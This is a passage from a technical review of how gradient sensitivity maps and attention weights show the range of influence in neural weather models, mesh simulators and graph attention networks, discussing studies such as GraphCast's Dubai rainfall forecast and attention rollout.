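The seven-node path shows what such a map should look like. Suppose the wind moves every temperature one node towards node 7 in each step. After three steps, node 6 has the temperature that node 3 had at the start. The transposed matrices move the gradient the other way, from node 6 to 5 to 4 to 3. The sensitive region therefore lies further upwind for longer forecasts.

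Programmers write an adjoint by hand and have to approximate processes that switch on and off, such as rain, whereas software can differentiate a neural network automatically because its operations have known derivatives. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, add that adjoints are useful only for forecasts shorter than about five days, because they describe only small changes around one forecast.

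A single gradient from a network also describes only small changes around one forecast, although some researchers present backpropagation as free of this limit. The network's advantage is that running it takes little compute, so one can compute a gradient, change the input a little, and repeat from the new input.

### Comparing a network with a physics model

In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) compared two sensitivity maps for Cyclone Xynthia, which hit western Europe in February 2010. One map came from SFNO, a neural network, and the other from the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based model. Both showed the sensitivity of the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours into the forecast. Unlike a graph network, SFNO mixes information through wave patterns that span the globe.

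Both maps highlighted a narrow filament of moist air stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal, and an S-shaped pattern in the north-south wind. When the forecast lengthened from 24 to 48 hours, the regions the network was sensitive to moved west, against the prevailing wind. The network's map was coarser, with lower peaks. It also showed a sensitivity high in the atmosphere that Baño-Medina and colleagues cannot explain physically and think may be spurious.

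They call the comparison purely qualitative. The two models started from different data, used different grids and variables, and defined kinetic energy slightly differently. The storm was also in the network's training data, though it made up only 0.01% of the samples.

They then tested the map by changing the input. They created a pattern based on the gradients and scaled it to the size of typical errors in such data. Adding it to the starting state strengthened the storm's winds, and subtracting it weakened them by nearly the same amount. This near symmetry means that the response was roughly linear for changes of a realistic size, and a gradient predicts such a response well. According to CW3E (2025), the research centre that led the study, the response also closely resembled that of the physics-based model.

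Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, report a broader comparison of more than 100 cases. For forecasts of about 48 hours, the sensitivities of machine-learning models and physics-based adjoints had a correlation above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 means that one map accounts for about half of the variation in the other, so the agreement is partial. Doyle and Lloveras consider GraphCast's gradients valid for ten days or more, but adjoints cannot be used to check them at that range.

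### Following a storm upstream

GraphDOP, a network from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), learns from satellite and weather-station measurements instead of from a reconstructed state of the atmosphere. Its encoder maps the measurements onto 40,320 nodes about 110 km apart. Attention layers then move the state forward in time, with each node attending only to a window of nearby nodes.

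Laloyaux and colleagues mapped, at three points in training, the gradient of a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, with respect to one satellite instrument's measurements. After 1,500 training steps, the sensitivities were small. After 50,000, the map showed a clear pattern, with the largest sensitivities to the west, where the island's strong and steady winds come from. The early map serves as a control, much like the maps from networks with random weights. The architecture was the same throughout, so the upwind pattern must come from training.

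A second set of maps concerns the remains of Hurricane Martin, which reached Ireland on 8 November 2022. The score was the surface pressure over Ireland, and the inputs were satellite measurements that respond to water vapour. For the 24-hour forecast, the most influential measurements lay slightly west of Ireland, where the storm was at the time. For the 48- and 72-hour forecasts, they lay further west, around other low-pressure systems.

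Laloyaux and colleagues call the highlighted region the "attention area", which is misleading because the maps show gradients through the whole network, not the weights of GraphDOP's attention layers. They also write at one point that the attention moves *east* as the forecast gets longer, which contradicts their own description of the maps.

The path example predicts this upstream movement, so these maps are good evidence that GraphDOP responds to roughly the right regions, but weaker evidence about how it uses the measurements. Laloyaux and colleagues compare the exchange of information between neighbouring nodes to the equations of motion in a physics-based model, but call these ideas "arguably speculations".

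They also bring over a second tool from weather forecasting, which estimates how much the latest measurements reduced the forecast error. Let $x_b$ be the starting state before the measurements are added, $x_a$ the state afterwards, and $e$ the forecast error. The estimate is

$$e(x_a) - e(x_b) \approx (x_a - x_b)^\top\, \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla e(x_a) + \nabla e(x_b)\big)$$

This is integrated gradients with $x_b$ as the baseline and the gradient sampled only at the two ends of the line. It is exact if the forecast responds linearly to the change. The baseline is easier to justify than in most uses of integrated gradients, because $x_b$ is the state forecasters would have used without the new measurements.

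### GraphCast and the Dubai storm

On 16 April 2024, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a square 100 km across around Dubai. The highest such total in GraphCast's training data for this area was 33 mm, yet the model predicted 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues asked how GraphCast could forecast a storm so much stronger than any it had been trained on for that area.

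They consider two explanations. In *extrapolation*, the model learns from weaker storms in the same area and extends the pattern to stronger ones. In *translocation*, it learns from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere.

The training data contained many candidates for translocation. Sun and colleagues used a tracking program to find winter storms of the same type between 20° and 50° north, excluding tropical cyclones. Many of these storms had brought at least as much rain as the Dubai storm, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The wind and the humidity around Dubai were each within the range of the training data for that area. Their combination, which carried an unprecedented amount of moisture northward, was outside that range but had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

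A gradient map was used to test whether GraphCast could use information from distant places. The model started at 12:00 UTC on 15 April and ran for a single six-hour step. The grid cell with the most predicted rain in a box around Dubai was chosen, and gradients were backpropagated from that cell's rainfall to the inputs. Maps for four input variables, including wind and humidity, use larger dots for stronger influence.

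The largest influence comes from around Dubai. Weaker influence extends from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, with the triangles of GraphCast's mesh clearly visible. Sun and colleagues describe this as a nearly global effective receptive field.

The triangular mesh pattern must come from the network's design, because the atmosphere contains no such triangles. In GraphCast, inputs from anywhere on the globe can affect each output, so distant inputs probably have some influence even before training. A map of the same network with random weights would show how much of the pattern training added, but Sun and colleagues do not report one.

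The map also covers only one moment, one grid cell and one step, and it doesn't show the total influence of distant points. If the nearest 1,000 of GraphCast's million or so grid points each had an influence of 1 and all the others only 0.001, the map would look local, although about half of the influence would come from distant points. A profile of total influence by distance in kilometres would show how much comes from far away.

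### Learning from storms elsewhere

Sun and colleagues argue that the global reach supports translocation. They suggest that because distant inputs affect the Dubai forecast, GraphCast could have learned from storms in other regions while learning to forecast rain around Dubai. In their analysis, they only "speculate" that this is one way GraphCast managed the forecast and call for more research to confirm it. In their list of main findings, they state more firmly that the success stems from translocation and that the nearly global receptive field makes this possible.

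The argument treats two kinds of dependence as one. The gradient map shows how today's forecast for Dubai depends on today's weather elsewhere. Translocation concerns how the forecast depends on *past* storms elsewhere, through the weights the network learned from them.

A network can apply what it learned in one region to another, even if its gradient map shows no influence between them. Suppose the rain at a node depends only on the moisture $m$ arriving from its upwind neighbour. The rain equals $m$ when $m$ is at most 5, and $2m-5$ when $m$ is larger. In the training data, $m$ never exceeds 4 in a dry region but reaches 10 in a wet one. A one-layer message-passing network uses the same weights at every node, so it can learn the steeper part of the rule from the wet region. If $m=8$ later arrives at a node in the dry region, the network correctly predicts 11. The gradient of that prediction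 with respect to every node in the wet region is exactly zero.

If each node had its own weights, the nodes in the dry region would have only their own data. They would probably extend the straight line and predict 8.

GraphCast also uses the same weights for every location. If it forecasts too little rain for a storm in Florida during training, the correction changes weights that it also uses for Dubai. This would happen even if each forecast depended only on the weather within a few hundred kilometres.

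Global reach is not sufficient for translocation either. If each grid point had its own linear model that took the whole world's weather as input, the gradient maps would be global, but the model for Dubai would learn only from Dubai's past rainfall. A storm in Florida would appear among its inputs, paired with whatever rain fell in Dubai that day, so the model would learn nothing from the storm about heavy rain in Dubai.

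So the map is not needed for the conclusion and would not be enough to establish it. Shared weights make translocation possible but do not guarantee it, because GraphCast also receives each point's coordinates and could have learned different rules for different places.

Changing the training data is a more direct test. Some of the same researchers had done this earlier with the weather model FourCastNet, as Sun and colleagues describe. When they removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data and trained the model from scratch, it could not forecast category 5 cyclones. When they removed those cyclones from only the Atlantic basin or only the Pacific basin, the model still had some skill at forecasting category 5 cyclones in that basin.

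Together, the two results are strong evidence that FourCastNet learned about strong cyclones in one ocean from those in another, and that it could not extrapolate to them from weaker ones. The results do not show whether it needed global reach to learn across oceans. Repeating the experiment with a network that has a small support would answer that question.

Nobody has run the equivalent experiment for GraphCast and the Dubai storm, and Sun and colleagues considered the retraining too expensive. Instead, they looked for signs of extrapolation by testing GraphCast on the five wettest storms of the same type in 2020–2023. Each brought more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. They take this as evidence against extrapolation, since the model underestimated even storms within the range of its training data. But they also find that GraphCast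 smooths out small-scale detail, which lowers the peaks of heavy rain, and concede that this could have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

### Influence that outruns sound

Distant influence in a six-hour forecast looks physically impossible. In six hours, a 50 m/s wind carries air 1,080 km, and sound travels about 7,300 km. Los Angeles, on the eastern edge of the Pacific, is about 13,400 km from Dubai, so even sound would need 11 hours to travel between them. Sun and colleagues cite similar limits from other researchers, about 2,150 km for the fastest jet-stream winds and 6,500 km for sound.

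These limits apply to causes. A forecast can also use an input that is merely correlated with the outcome. Suppose a large weather pattern spans two distant places, so that measurements at both carry information about the coming temperature $T$ at the first place. Relative to its average, $T$ has a variance of 1. The nearby input is $T$ plus an error with a variance of 0.25, and the distant one is $T$ plus an independent error with a variance of 1. The best linear forecast weights each input by the inverse of its error variance:

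$$\hat T = \frac{4\,x_{\text{near}} + 1\,x_{\text{far}}}{1 + 4 + 1}$$

The distant input accounts for a fifth of the total influence, and leaving it out would make the forecast worse. But if someone could warm the air at the distant place, the network's forecast for the first place would rise, even though the actual temperature there would stay the same.

The network therefore does depend on the distant input, and this dependence may be useful even though it doesn't match any physical effect. But if the usual pattern breaks down, for instance in a changed climate, the correlation may disappear and the forecast will get worse. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a large receptive field makes it easier for a model to learn spurious relationships. They also mention work on a simpler atmospheric model whose emulators needed input from far away to capture correlations left by fast-moving waves.

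Physical speed limits are still a useful check. If an input is too far away to physically affect the output within the time step, its influence must reflect either correlation or something about the network itself. The influence of a closer input could reflect either of these or a physical cause.

### A gradient map next to an experiment

In *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025) compared gradient maps with a direct intervention. Their model, ConvCastNet, is a convolutional network on a coarse grid that forecasts in 12-hour steps. After each step, they replaced the forecast in one region with the true weather and let the model forecast the rest. If the forecast elsewhere improved, errors must have been spreading from that region.

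After eight days, the benefit of correcting the tropics had spread only 10 to 15 degrees beyond the corrected zone and was not statistically significant in the mid-latitudes. By contrast, correcting the stratosphere or the lowest part of the atmosphere improved mid-latitude forecasts substantially.

The gradient maps agreed with this only in part. They show how sensitive the eight-day forecast error in a band of latitudes is to the starting state, using absolute values averaged over three years. For a band around 31° north, the maps showed sensitivity to humidity near the equator, in line with the experiment. They also showed sensitivity to tropical humidity for a band around 45° north, although correcting the tropics had no significant effect there. Perkan and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as consistent in their conclusions.

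They suggest that the tropical influence on the northern band is negligible compared with that band's sensitivity to regions further north. Another possible reason is that a gradient measures the effect of each unit of error, while the benefit of a correction also depends on the size of the error. An error of 0.1 with a sensitivity of 2 changes the result by 0.2, but an error of 1 with a sensitivity of 1 changes it by 1. Averaging absolute values also keeps effects that would cancel when many inputs change together. Even a correct map can therefore be bright in regions where better data would not improve the forecast.

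### Using gradients to improve the starting state

Vonich and Hakim used gradients to find out how good a forecast could have been with slightly different starting data. In their 2024 study, they took GraphCast's ten-day forecast of the heatwave that struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021, which had missed the event. They computed the gradient of the forecast error with respect to the starting state and moved that state a small step in the direction that lowered the error:

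$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. They repeated this step up to 100 times with the network's weights frozen. The method needs the true weather of the following ten days, so it cannot produce a forecast in advance.

The error over the region fell by more than 90%, although no temperature changed by more than about 1°C and no wind speed by more than about 1 m/s. Small changes to the inputs can therefore greatly change GraphCast's forecast, and its gradients are good enough to find them. Doyle and Lloveras, who applied the method to a storm in February 2026, note that the pattern of changes shifts from one repetition to the next, so a single gradient map is only a first guess at the best change.

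The changes might have corrected errors in the starting data or compensated for errors in GraphCast. To distinguish these possibilities, Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting state to Pangu-Weather, a network with a very different architecture. Its forecast of the heatwave also improved greatly, and they concluded that errors in GraphCast played little part.

A larger test, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), weakened that conclusion. It repeated the procedure for 732 starting times in 2020. GraphCast's error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. But the benefit transferred poorly to Pangu-Weather, where the new starting states reduced the error at four days by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and made some forecasts worse. Vonich and Hakim now think that the changes to the starting states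 correct both kinds of error.

Part of the gap may come from the test. GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, while Pangu-Weather can use only one. Pangu-Weather also lacks two of GraphCast's variables and needs the data on a finer grid.

Another concern is that the changes resemble adversarial examples, the tiny alterations that make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Vonich and Hakim reply that such attacks increase a network's error, while their method reduces it. This is not a strong reply, because an attack that steers a classifier towards a chosen wrong label also minimises an error, measured against that label.

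Their better argument is that the average change makes physical sense. It strengthens the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies suggest that the starting data underestimate this circulation. But adding this average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each case, which are much harder to check against known physics. GraphCast's mesh was also faintly visible in the changes, as it was in the Dubai map.

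### Engineering meshes

Engineers train mesh networks to replace slow simulations of flowing air, water or heat. How far across the mesh these networks need to draw information from depends on whether they predict the next moment or the final, steady state.

Take a metal rod divided into 100 equal pieces, with a node at each joint and the two ends held at fixed temperatures. Over a short time step, heat moves only between neighbours:

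$$T_i^{\text{new}} = T_i + r\,(T_{i-1} - 2T_i + T_{i+1})$$

With $r=0.25$, half of the influence on a node's new temperature comes from the node itself and a quarter from each neighbour, so the mean distance is half a hop. Once the temperatures stop changing, they form a straight line from one end to the other. The middle node's temperature is then the average of the two end temperatures, and the starting temperatures in between have no influence. Each end is 50 hops away, so the mean distance is now 50 hops, although the physics is the same.

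How many hops an influence travels in a short time step depends on its speed. With nodes 1 cm apart and a step of one millisecond, air flowing at 10 m/s moves one hop, while sound travels 34. Many simulations treat the fluid as incompressible, which amounts to assuming an infinite speed of sound. In these simulations, the pressure at every point depends on the whole domain, however short the step.

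*Read, Write, Relax* (Kumar, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares networks on steady airflow through a branched duct, with about 60,000 mesh cells. A message-passing network improved quickly at first, but after 300 passes through the training data, its errors at every spatial scale had stopped falling. A second network exchanges information across the whole mesh through a small set of summary vectors. Its large-scale errors kept falling, but it did poorly on fine detail. A network that alternates the two methods had lower errors at all scales.

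Kumar and colleagues attribute the message-passing network's failure to its short reach, since the mesh is many more hops across than the network has layers. That fits the rod example, but they infer it from errors at different spatial scales and did not map gradients. Even a gradient map could miss a dependence on the inlet if every node had the incoming air speed as a feature.

Few studies have measured gradient maps for engineering problems. The closest example is Lan and colleagues' analysis, described earlier, of a convolutional network for metals.

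Some published maps of engineering meshes look like gradient maps but show which nodes an added module selects as important. *FIGNN* (Raut, Maulik and Barwey, 2025) adds such a module to a trained graph network and selects a separate set of nodes for each predicted variable. It was tested on a simplified climate model and on air flowing over a backward-facing step, a standard test case in which the flow separates behind a sudden drop. The selected nodes clustered around recognisable structures in the flow.

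Raut and colleagues train the module to select nodes where the prediction error is large, so the regions it highlights are those where the network tends to be wrong. This is useful for deciding where to refine the mesh. They describe these nodes as the regions that drive the forecast, but the inputs responsible for a prediction there could lie elsewhere, for example upstream of the step.

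## Attention weights as maps of influence between nodes

Attention weights look like a map of influence between nodes, and they can be read from a single forward pass without backpropagation. When Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced the graph attention network in *Graph Attention Networks*, they suggested that analysing the learned weights might make the network easier to interpret. Researchers disagree about whether such weights explain a prediction, though mainly in the context of language models. A distance map raises the narrower question of whether the weights show how far away the influential nodes are.

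### From weights to distances

To make a distance map for one head of one layer, a researcher takes the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ of a receiving node $i$ and adds up those of all nodes at the same hop distance. Averaging over receiving nodes gives a distance profile. The mean of the profile at node $i$ is the attention distance:

$$D_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, d(i,j)$$

This is Bamberger and colleagues' normalised range with attention weights in place of shares of influence.

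Some plots show the average weight per node at each distance instead of the sum, which can give the opposite impression. The citation graph Cora has 2,708 nodes with about four neighbours each. If a head gives all nodes equal weight, a node and its neighbours together receive only 0.2% of the weight, so nearly all the attention goes further than one hop. The plot of averages is flat, however, which looks like an even split between near and far. In this case, a high attention distance may reflect only the size of the graph, as with gradient range.

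Averaging over heads also loses information. If one head attends only to the node itself and another only to a node six hops away, their average attention distance is three hops, though neither head attends to any node at that distance. An equal average also overstates a head's influence if the next step multiplies that head's output by small numbers.

Each layer of a graph attention network, unlike a layer of a graph transformer, attends only to nodes within one hop, so a longer-range map has to combine layers.

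### One ranking for all receiving nodes

The original graph attention network computes the score of node $j$ for node $i$ as

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big)$$

and applies the softmax over $i$ and its neighbours. Here $W$ and $a$ are learned, and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, here 0.2.

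Brody, Alon and Yahav proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) that this formula ranks nodes in the same order for every receiving node. Splitting $a$ into two halves, $a_1$ and $a_2$, turns the score into $\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(a_1^\top W h_i + a_2^\top W h_j)$. The first term is the same for all neighbours of a given receiving node. LeakyReLU and the softmax preserve order, so the ranking depends only on the second term, which does not involve the receiving node.

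If the second term is 2, 1 and 0 for three neighbours and the receiving node's own term is 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the receiving node's term is −2 instead, the scores become 0, −0.2 and −0.4, and the weights become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The receiving node's term can change how even the weights are, but not their order.

A high attention weight on a neighbour is therefore weak evidence of a special connection to the receiving node, since that neighbour ranks above the same other nodes wherever they appear together. Using several heads helps only partly, because each head has its own fixed ranking.

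Brody and colleagues repair the formula by applying $a$ after the LeakyReLU:

$$e_{ij} = a^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big)$$

For example, this version, GATv2, can compute the score $-0.8\,|h_i - h_j|$ for nodes with one feature each, so every node attends most to the neighbours that resemble it. The original formula cannot do this.

"How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?" compares the original graph attention network (GAT) with a modified version, GATv2, on a lookup task. Each of $k$ key nodes holds a letter and a number, each of $k$ query nodes holds only a letter, and every query node has to output the number that goes with its letter. With one head, GAT could not fit even the training examples. With eight heads, it fitted them but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both with a single head, even for $k=100$. Like GATv2, the dot-product attention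 of graph transformers can rank nodes differently for different receiving nodes, because it multiplies the query by the key instead of adding them.

### What a weight leaves out

Even a weight specific to the receiving node doesn't reflect the value it multiplies, so a large weight can accompany a small contribution, as in the earlier softmax example. Attention maps can therefore misrepresent how far away the most influential nodes are. Suppose a node attends to one node a hop away, with weight 0.9 and value 0.1, and to another six hops away, with weight 0.1 and value 5. The nearer node contributes 0.09 to the output, while the farther one has a ninth of the weight but contributes 0.5, more than five times as much.

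Contributions still do not show how the output responds to a change, because an input affects the scores as well as the values. Take the output $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where the weights $\alpha_j$ are the softmax of the scores $s_j$. Raising $s_j$ raises $\alpha_j$ at the rate $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$ and changes every other weight $\alpha_k$ at the rate $-\alpha_k\alpha_j$. Adding up the effects on the output gives

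$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j v_j - \alpha_j\sum_k \alpha_k v_k = \alpha_j\,(v_j - o)$$

A higher score for node $j$ therefore raises the output only if $v_j$ is above the current output. In the example, $o = 0.59$. Raising the near node's score would lower the output, because the derivative with respect to that score is $0.9\,(0.1-0.59) = -0.441$. For the distant node, the derivative is $0.1\,(5-0.59) = 0.441$.

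The full derivative with respect to the input of an attended node has a term for each route:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_j\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_j} + \alpha_j\,(v_j-o)\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_j}$$

If each input raises both its value and its score at a rate of 1, the derivatives are $0.9-0.441=0.459$ and $0.1+0.441=0.541$. The same layer then has three different ranges:

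| | Share of near node | Share of distant node | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 90% | 10% | 1.5 hops |
| Contribution | 15% | 85% | 5.2 hops |
| Influence | 46% | 54% | 3.7 hops |

The receiving node also has an influence that the table omits. Its features determine the query, so they affect every score. Nicolicioiu and Duta found the same routes in their simplified layer without softmax. When each node has a single number, the value route and the score route contribute equally, which explains the factor of 2 in their result that expected influence is proportional to $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_p, X_i)$.

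### Weighting by the length of the vectors

A simple fix is to measure each input's contribution instead of its weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) use the length of the vector that each input adds to the output, $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j)\rVert$, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix.

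Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that many heads give large weights to the separator, a marker between paragraphs that carries little meaning. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. One explanation is that a head's weights have to sum to one, so when there is nothing useful to collect, the weight goes to a token that has little effect on the output.

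For ordinary words, attention weight and vector length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). Common words tended to have shorter vectors but not smaller weights.

In the two-node example, this measure gives the "contribution" row of the table. It corrects for the size of the values but omits the effect that passes through the attention scores. It also ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both look important even though they cancel.

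### Residual connections and several layers

Most attention layers also have a residual connection, which the attention weights do not reflect. If a node's previous state is 10 and the attention output is 0.59, about 94% of the new state comes from the old one.

A second difficulty is that the attention weight on node $j$ in later layers applies to $j$'s current state, which already contains information from other nodes.

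Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose attention rollout to deal with both problems. They average the weights over heads to get one matrix $A_\ell$ per layer, mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the layers:

$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2\, \hat A_1$$

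Take a path of three nodes. In the first layer, node 1 gives itself a weight of 0.2 and node 2 a weight of 0.8, while node 2 gives weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to nodes 1, 2 and 3. In the second layer, node 1 gives itself 0.4 and node 2 gets 0.6. After mixing with the identity, node 1's second-layer weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and its row of the rollout is

$$0.7\,(0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0) + 0.3\,(0.05,\ 0.55,\ 0.4) = (0.435,\ 0.445,\ 0.12)$$

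The table compares this with two simpler maps made from the same weights.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer only | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.6 hops |
| Both layers, no residual connection | 14% | 38% | 48% | 1.3 hops |
| Rollout | 43.5% | 44.5% | 12% | 0.7 hops |

Rollout gives the residual connection a weight of one half by convention, without measuring its actual contribution. If attention supplied only a tenth of each new state, node 3's share would be 0.5% instead of 12%. Rollout also omits the value vectors and the other calculations within a layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the network's states change.

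Rollout also does not depend on which output the researcher wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that a classifier's rollout map is the same whichever class scores highest. A gradient map, by contrast, can differ from class to class.

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so node 3 scores 0.3 in the example instead of 0.12.

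### Attention and gradients in the same network

To test these methods, Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients in one trained network, a six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they ranked the words by attention, by input gradient and by how much the prediction changed when they blanked out each word. The table gives the average rank correlations for the last layer.

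| | With gradients | With blanking out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.61 | 0.70 |

In the third layer, raw attention had a slightly negative correlation with both. Combining layers clearly helped in this model but made little difference in a larger language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. There, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

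Attention distance and gradient range can differ even when the rank correlation is perfect. For three nodes zero, one and six hops away, shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give the same ranking as shares of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, but the mean distance is 1.5 hops in the first case and about 0.05 in the second. Comparing the ranges requires computing both distance profiles for the same output nodes of the same graph network.

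### Counting every appearance of an edge

Researchers often score an edge in a graph attention network by its average attention weight over all layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that averaging ignores where the edge comes in the calculation. They use the computation tree, which has the output node at its root and, below each node, all the nodes it attends to in the previous layer, including itself. An edge can appear in this tree several times.

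In their example, the edge from node 40 to node 27, the output node of a two-layer network, appears twice. In the last layer it has a weight of 0.25. In the first layer it has a weight of 0.9, but the information then has to pass through node 27's attention to itself, which has a weight of 0.25. The score is

$$0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$$

compared with 0.575 for the average over layers. For the edge from $i$ to $j$ and the output node $v$, the general formula is

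$$\phi^{\,v}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_{m+1}\big]_{vj}\,\big[A_m\big]_{ji}$$

The first factor is the attention-weighted sum of the routes from $j$ to the output node through the later layers. For the last layer, it is 1 if $j$ is the output node and 0 otherwise. The score of an edge two hops away therefore excludes its last-layer weight, which cannot affect the output, whereas the average over layers includes it.

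Shin and colleagues tested the scores on seven real datasets. For 100 output nodes in each, they set one edge's attention score to zero before the softmax and measured how much the network's confidence in its prediction fell. In the original graph attention network, the correlation between an edge's score and this fall was 0.69 to 0.88, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for the average over layers.

In GATv2, the correlation was only 0.03 to 0.27, which hardly supports the paper's general conclusion that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable". The scores were better at identifying edges that changed the predicted class when masked. Their performance on this task ranged from 0.64 to nearly 1 in GATv2, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5.

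Two features of the test make the results harder to interpret. Setting a score to zero reduces an edge's weight only if the score was positive. If two neighbours both have a score of −1, setting one score to zero raises that neighbour's weight from 0.5 to 0.73. The test also compares the new scores only with layer averages and random numbers, neither of which favours edges near the output node. Adding up an edge's weights across all its appearances, without the factors for later layers, already gave correlations of 0.77 to 0.81 in two-layer networks on three citation datasets. Scoring edges by their number of appearances alone would show how much the learned weights add.

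A second experiment compares attention and gradients in the same graph networks. The correct edges form small house-shaped patterns in one dataset and the path from an infected node to the output node in the other. The table shows how well each method separated these edges from the rest in three-layer networks, where 1 is a perfect score.

| | Computation tree | Average over layers | Plain gradient |
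|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, original network | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Houses, GATv2 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Infection, original network | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Infection, GATv2 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The same attention weights can thus score higher or lower than the gradient, depending on how one combines them. These scores measure agreement with the planted edges, but a network may have used other edges.

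### Attention graphs

In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) combined a graph transformer's attention weights into one matrix for the whole network by averaging over heads and multiplying across layers. They trained small networks with one or two layers on seven datasets of papers, Wikipedia articles and university web pages. Some networks could attend freely to all nodes, while others had a built-in preference for nearby nodes.

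In the networks with no preference for nearby nodes, the average weight of a node outside the direct neighbourhood was 0.55 to 1.28 times that of a node inside it, so attention hardly depended on whether two nodes had an edge. El and colleagues also kept only the largest weights, about as many as the graph has edges, and compared them with the real edges. The overlap score was below 4% on every dataset, versus 28% to 86% for networks that favour nearby nodes.

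Despite these differences, the two kinds of network were about equally accurate on the web pages, where linked pages usually belong to different categories. On Cora, where linked papers usually share a topic, free attention was less accurate, at 69% compared with about 85%.

For the networks that favour nearby nodes, the ratio was at most 0.03 and usually rounded to 0.00. Because the ratio compares averages per node, a value this small does not show that attention is purely local. On Cora, about 2,700 nodes lie outside the neighbourhood and only five inside, so with a ratio just under 0.005, which rounds to 0.00, more than 70% of the total weight would still fall outside.

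In the networks with free attention, nearly all nodes gave large weights to the same few nodes. El and colleagues suggest that the network classifies each node by comparing it with these "reference nodes". The reference nodes may instead work like the separator in BERT, which receives large weights but has short vectors and so adds little to the output. The weights alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but measuring the vectors or changing the reference nodes' features could be. Either way, such nodes would add long-range attention to a distance map.

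El and colleagues acknowledge that their matrix leaves out nonlinear steps between layers and may oversimplify by merging attention heads. The matrix also leaves out the residual connections, although their networks have them. In the three-node example, leaving them out raised the most distant node's share from 12% to 48%.

### When attention finds the right nodes

Some networks use attention to weight each node when they pool all the nodes into a prediction for the whole graph. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, tested whether these weights are concentrated on the nodes that matter. In one task, the network counts the green nodes in a graph, so the ideal weights are equal for all green nodes and zero for the rest. In another, it counts triangles, and a node's ideal weight is proportional to the number of triangles it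 belongs to.

Under typical conditions, attention made little difference to accuracy or even reduced it. Attention helped greatly when its weights started from suitable values or when training included the ideal weights as targets. The gain was more than 60% in some tasks.

Learned attention also identified the important nodes poorly. On the colour task, two networks with attention scored 0.75 and 0.72 for separating green nodes from others, where guessing scores 0.5. Knyazev and colleagues also trained networks without attention, deleted one node at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. These changes separated the green nodes with a score above 0.99. The networks with and without attention were about equally accurate on graphs like those in training, so accurate predictions did not guarantee correct weights. Training attention to match the deletion scores improved it, and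 this method does not require knowing the ideal weights.

### A mesh model with an exact split

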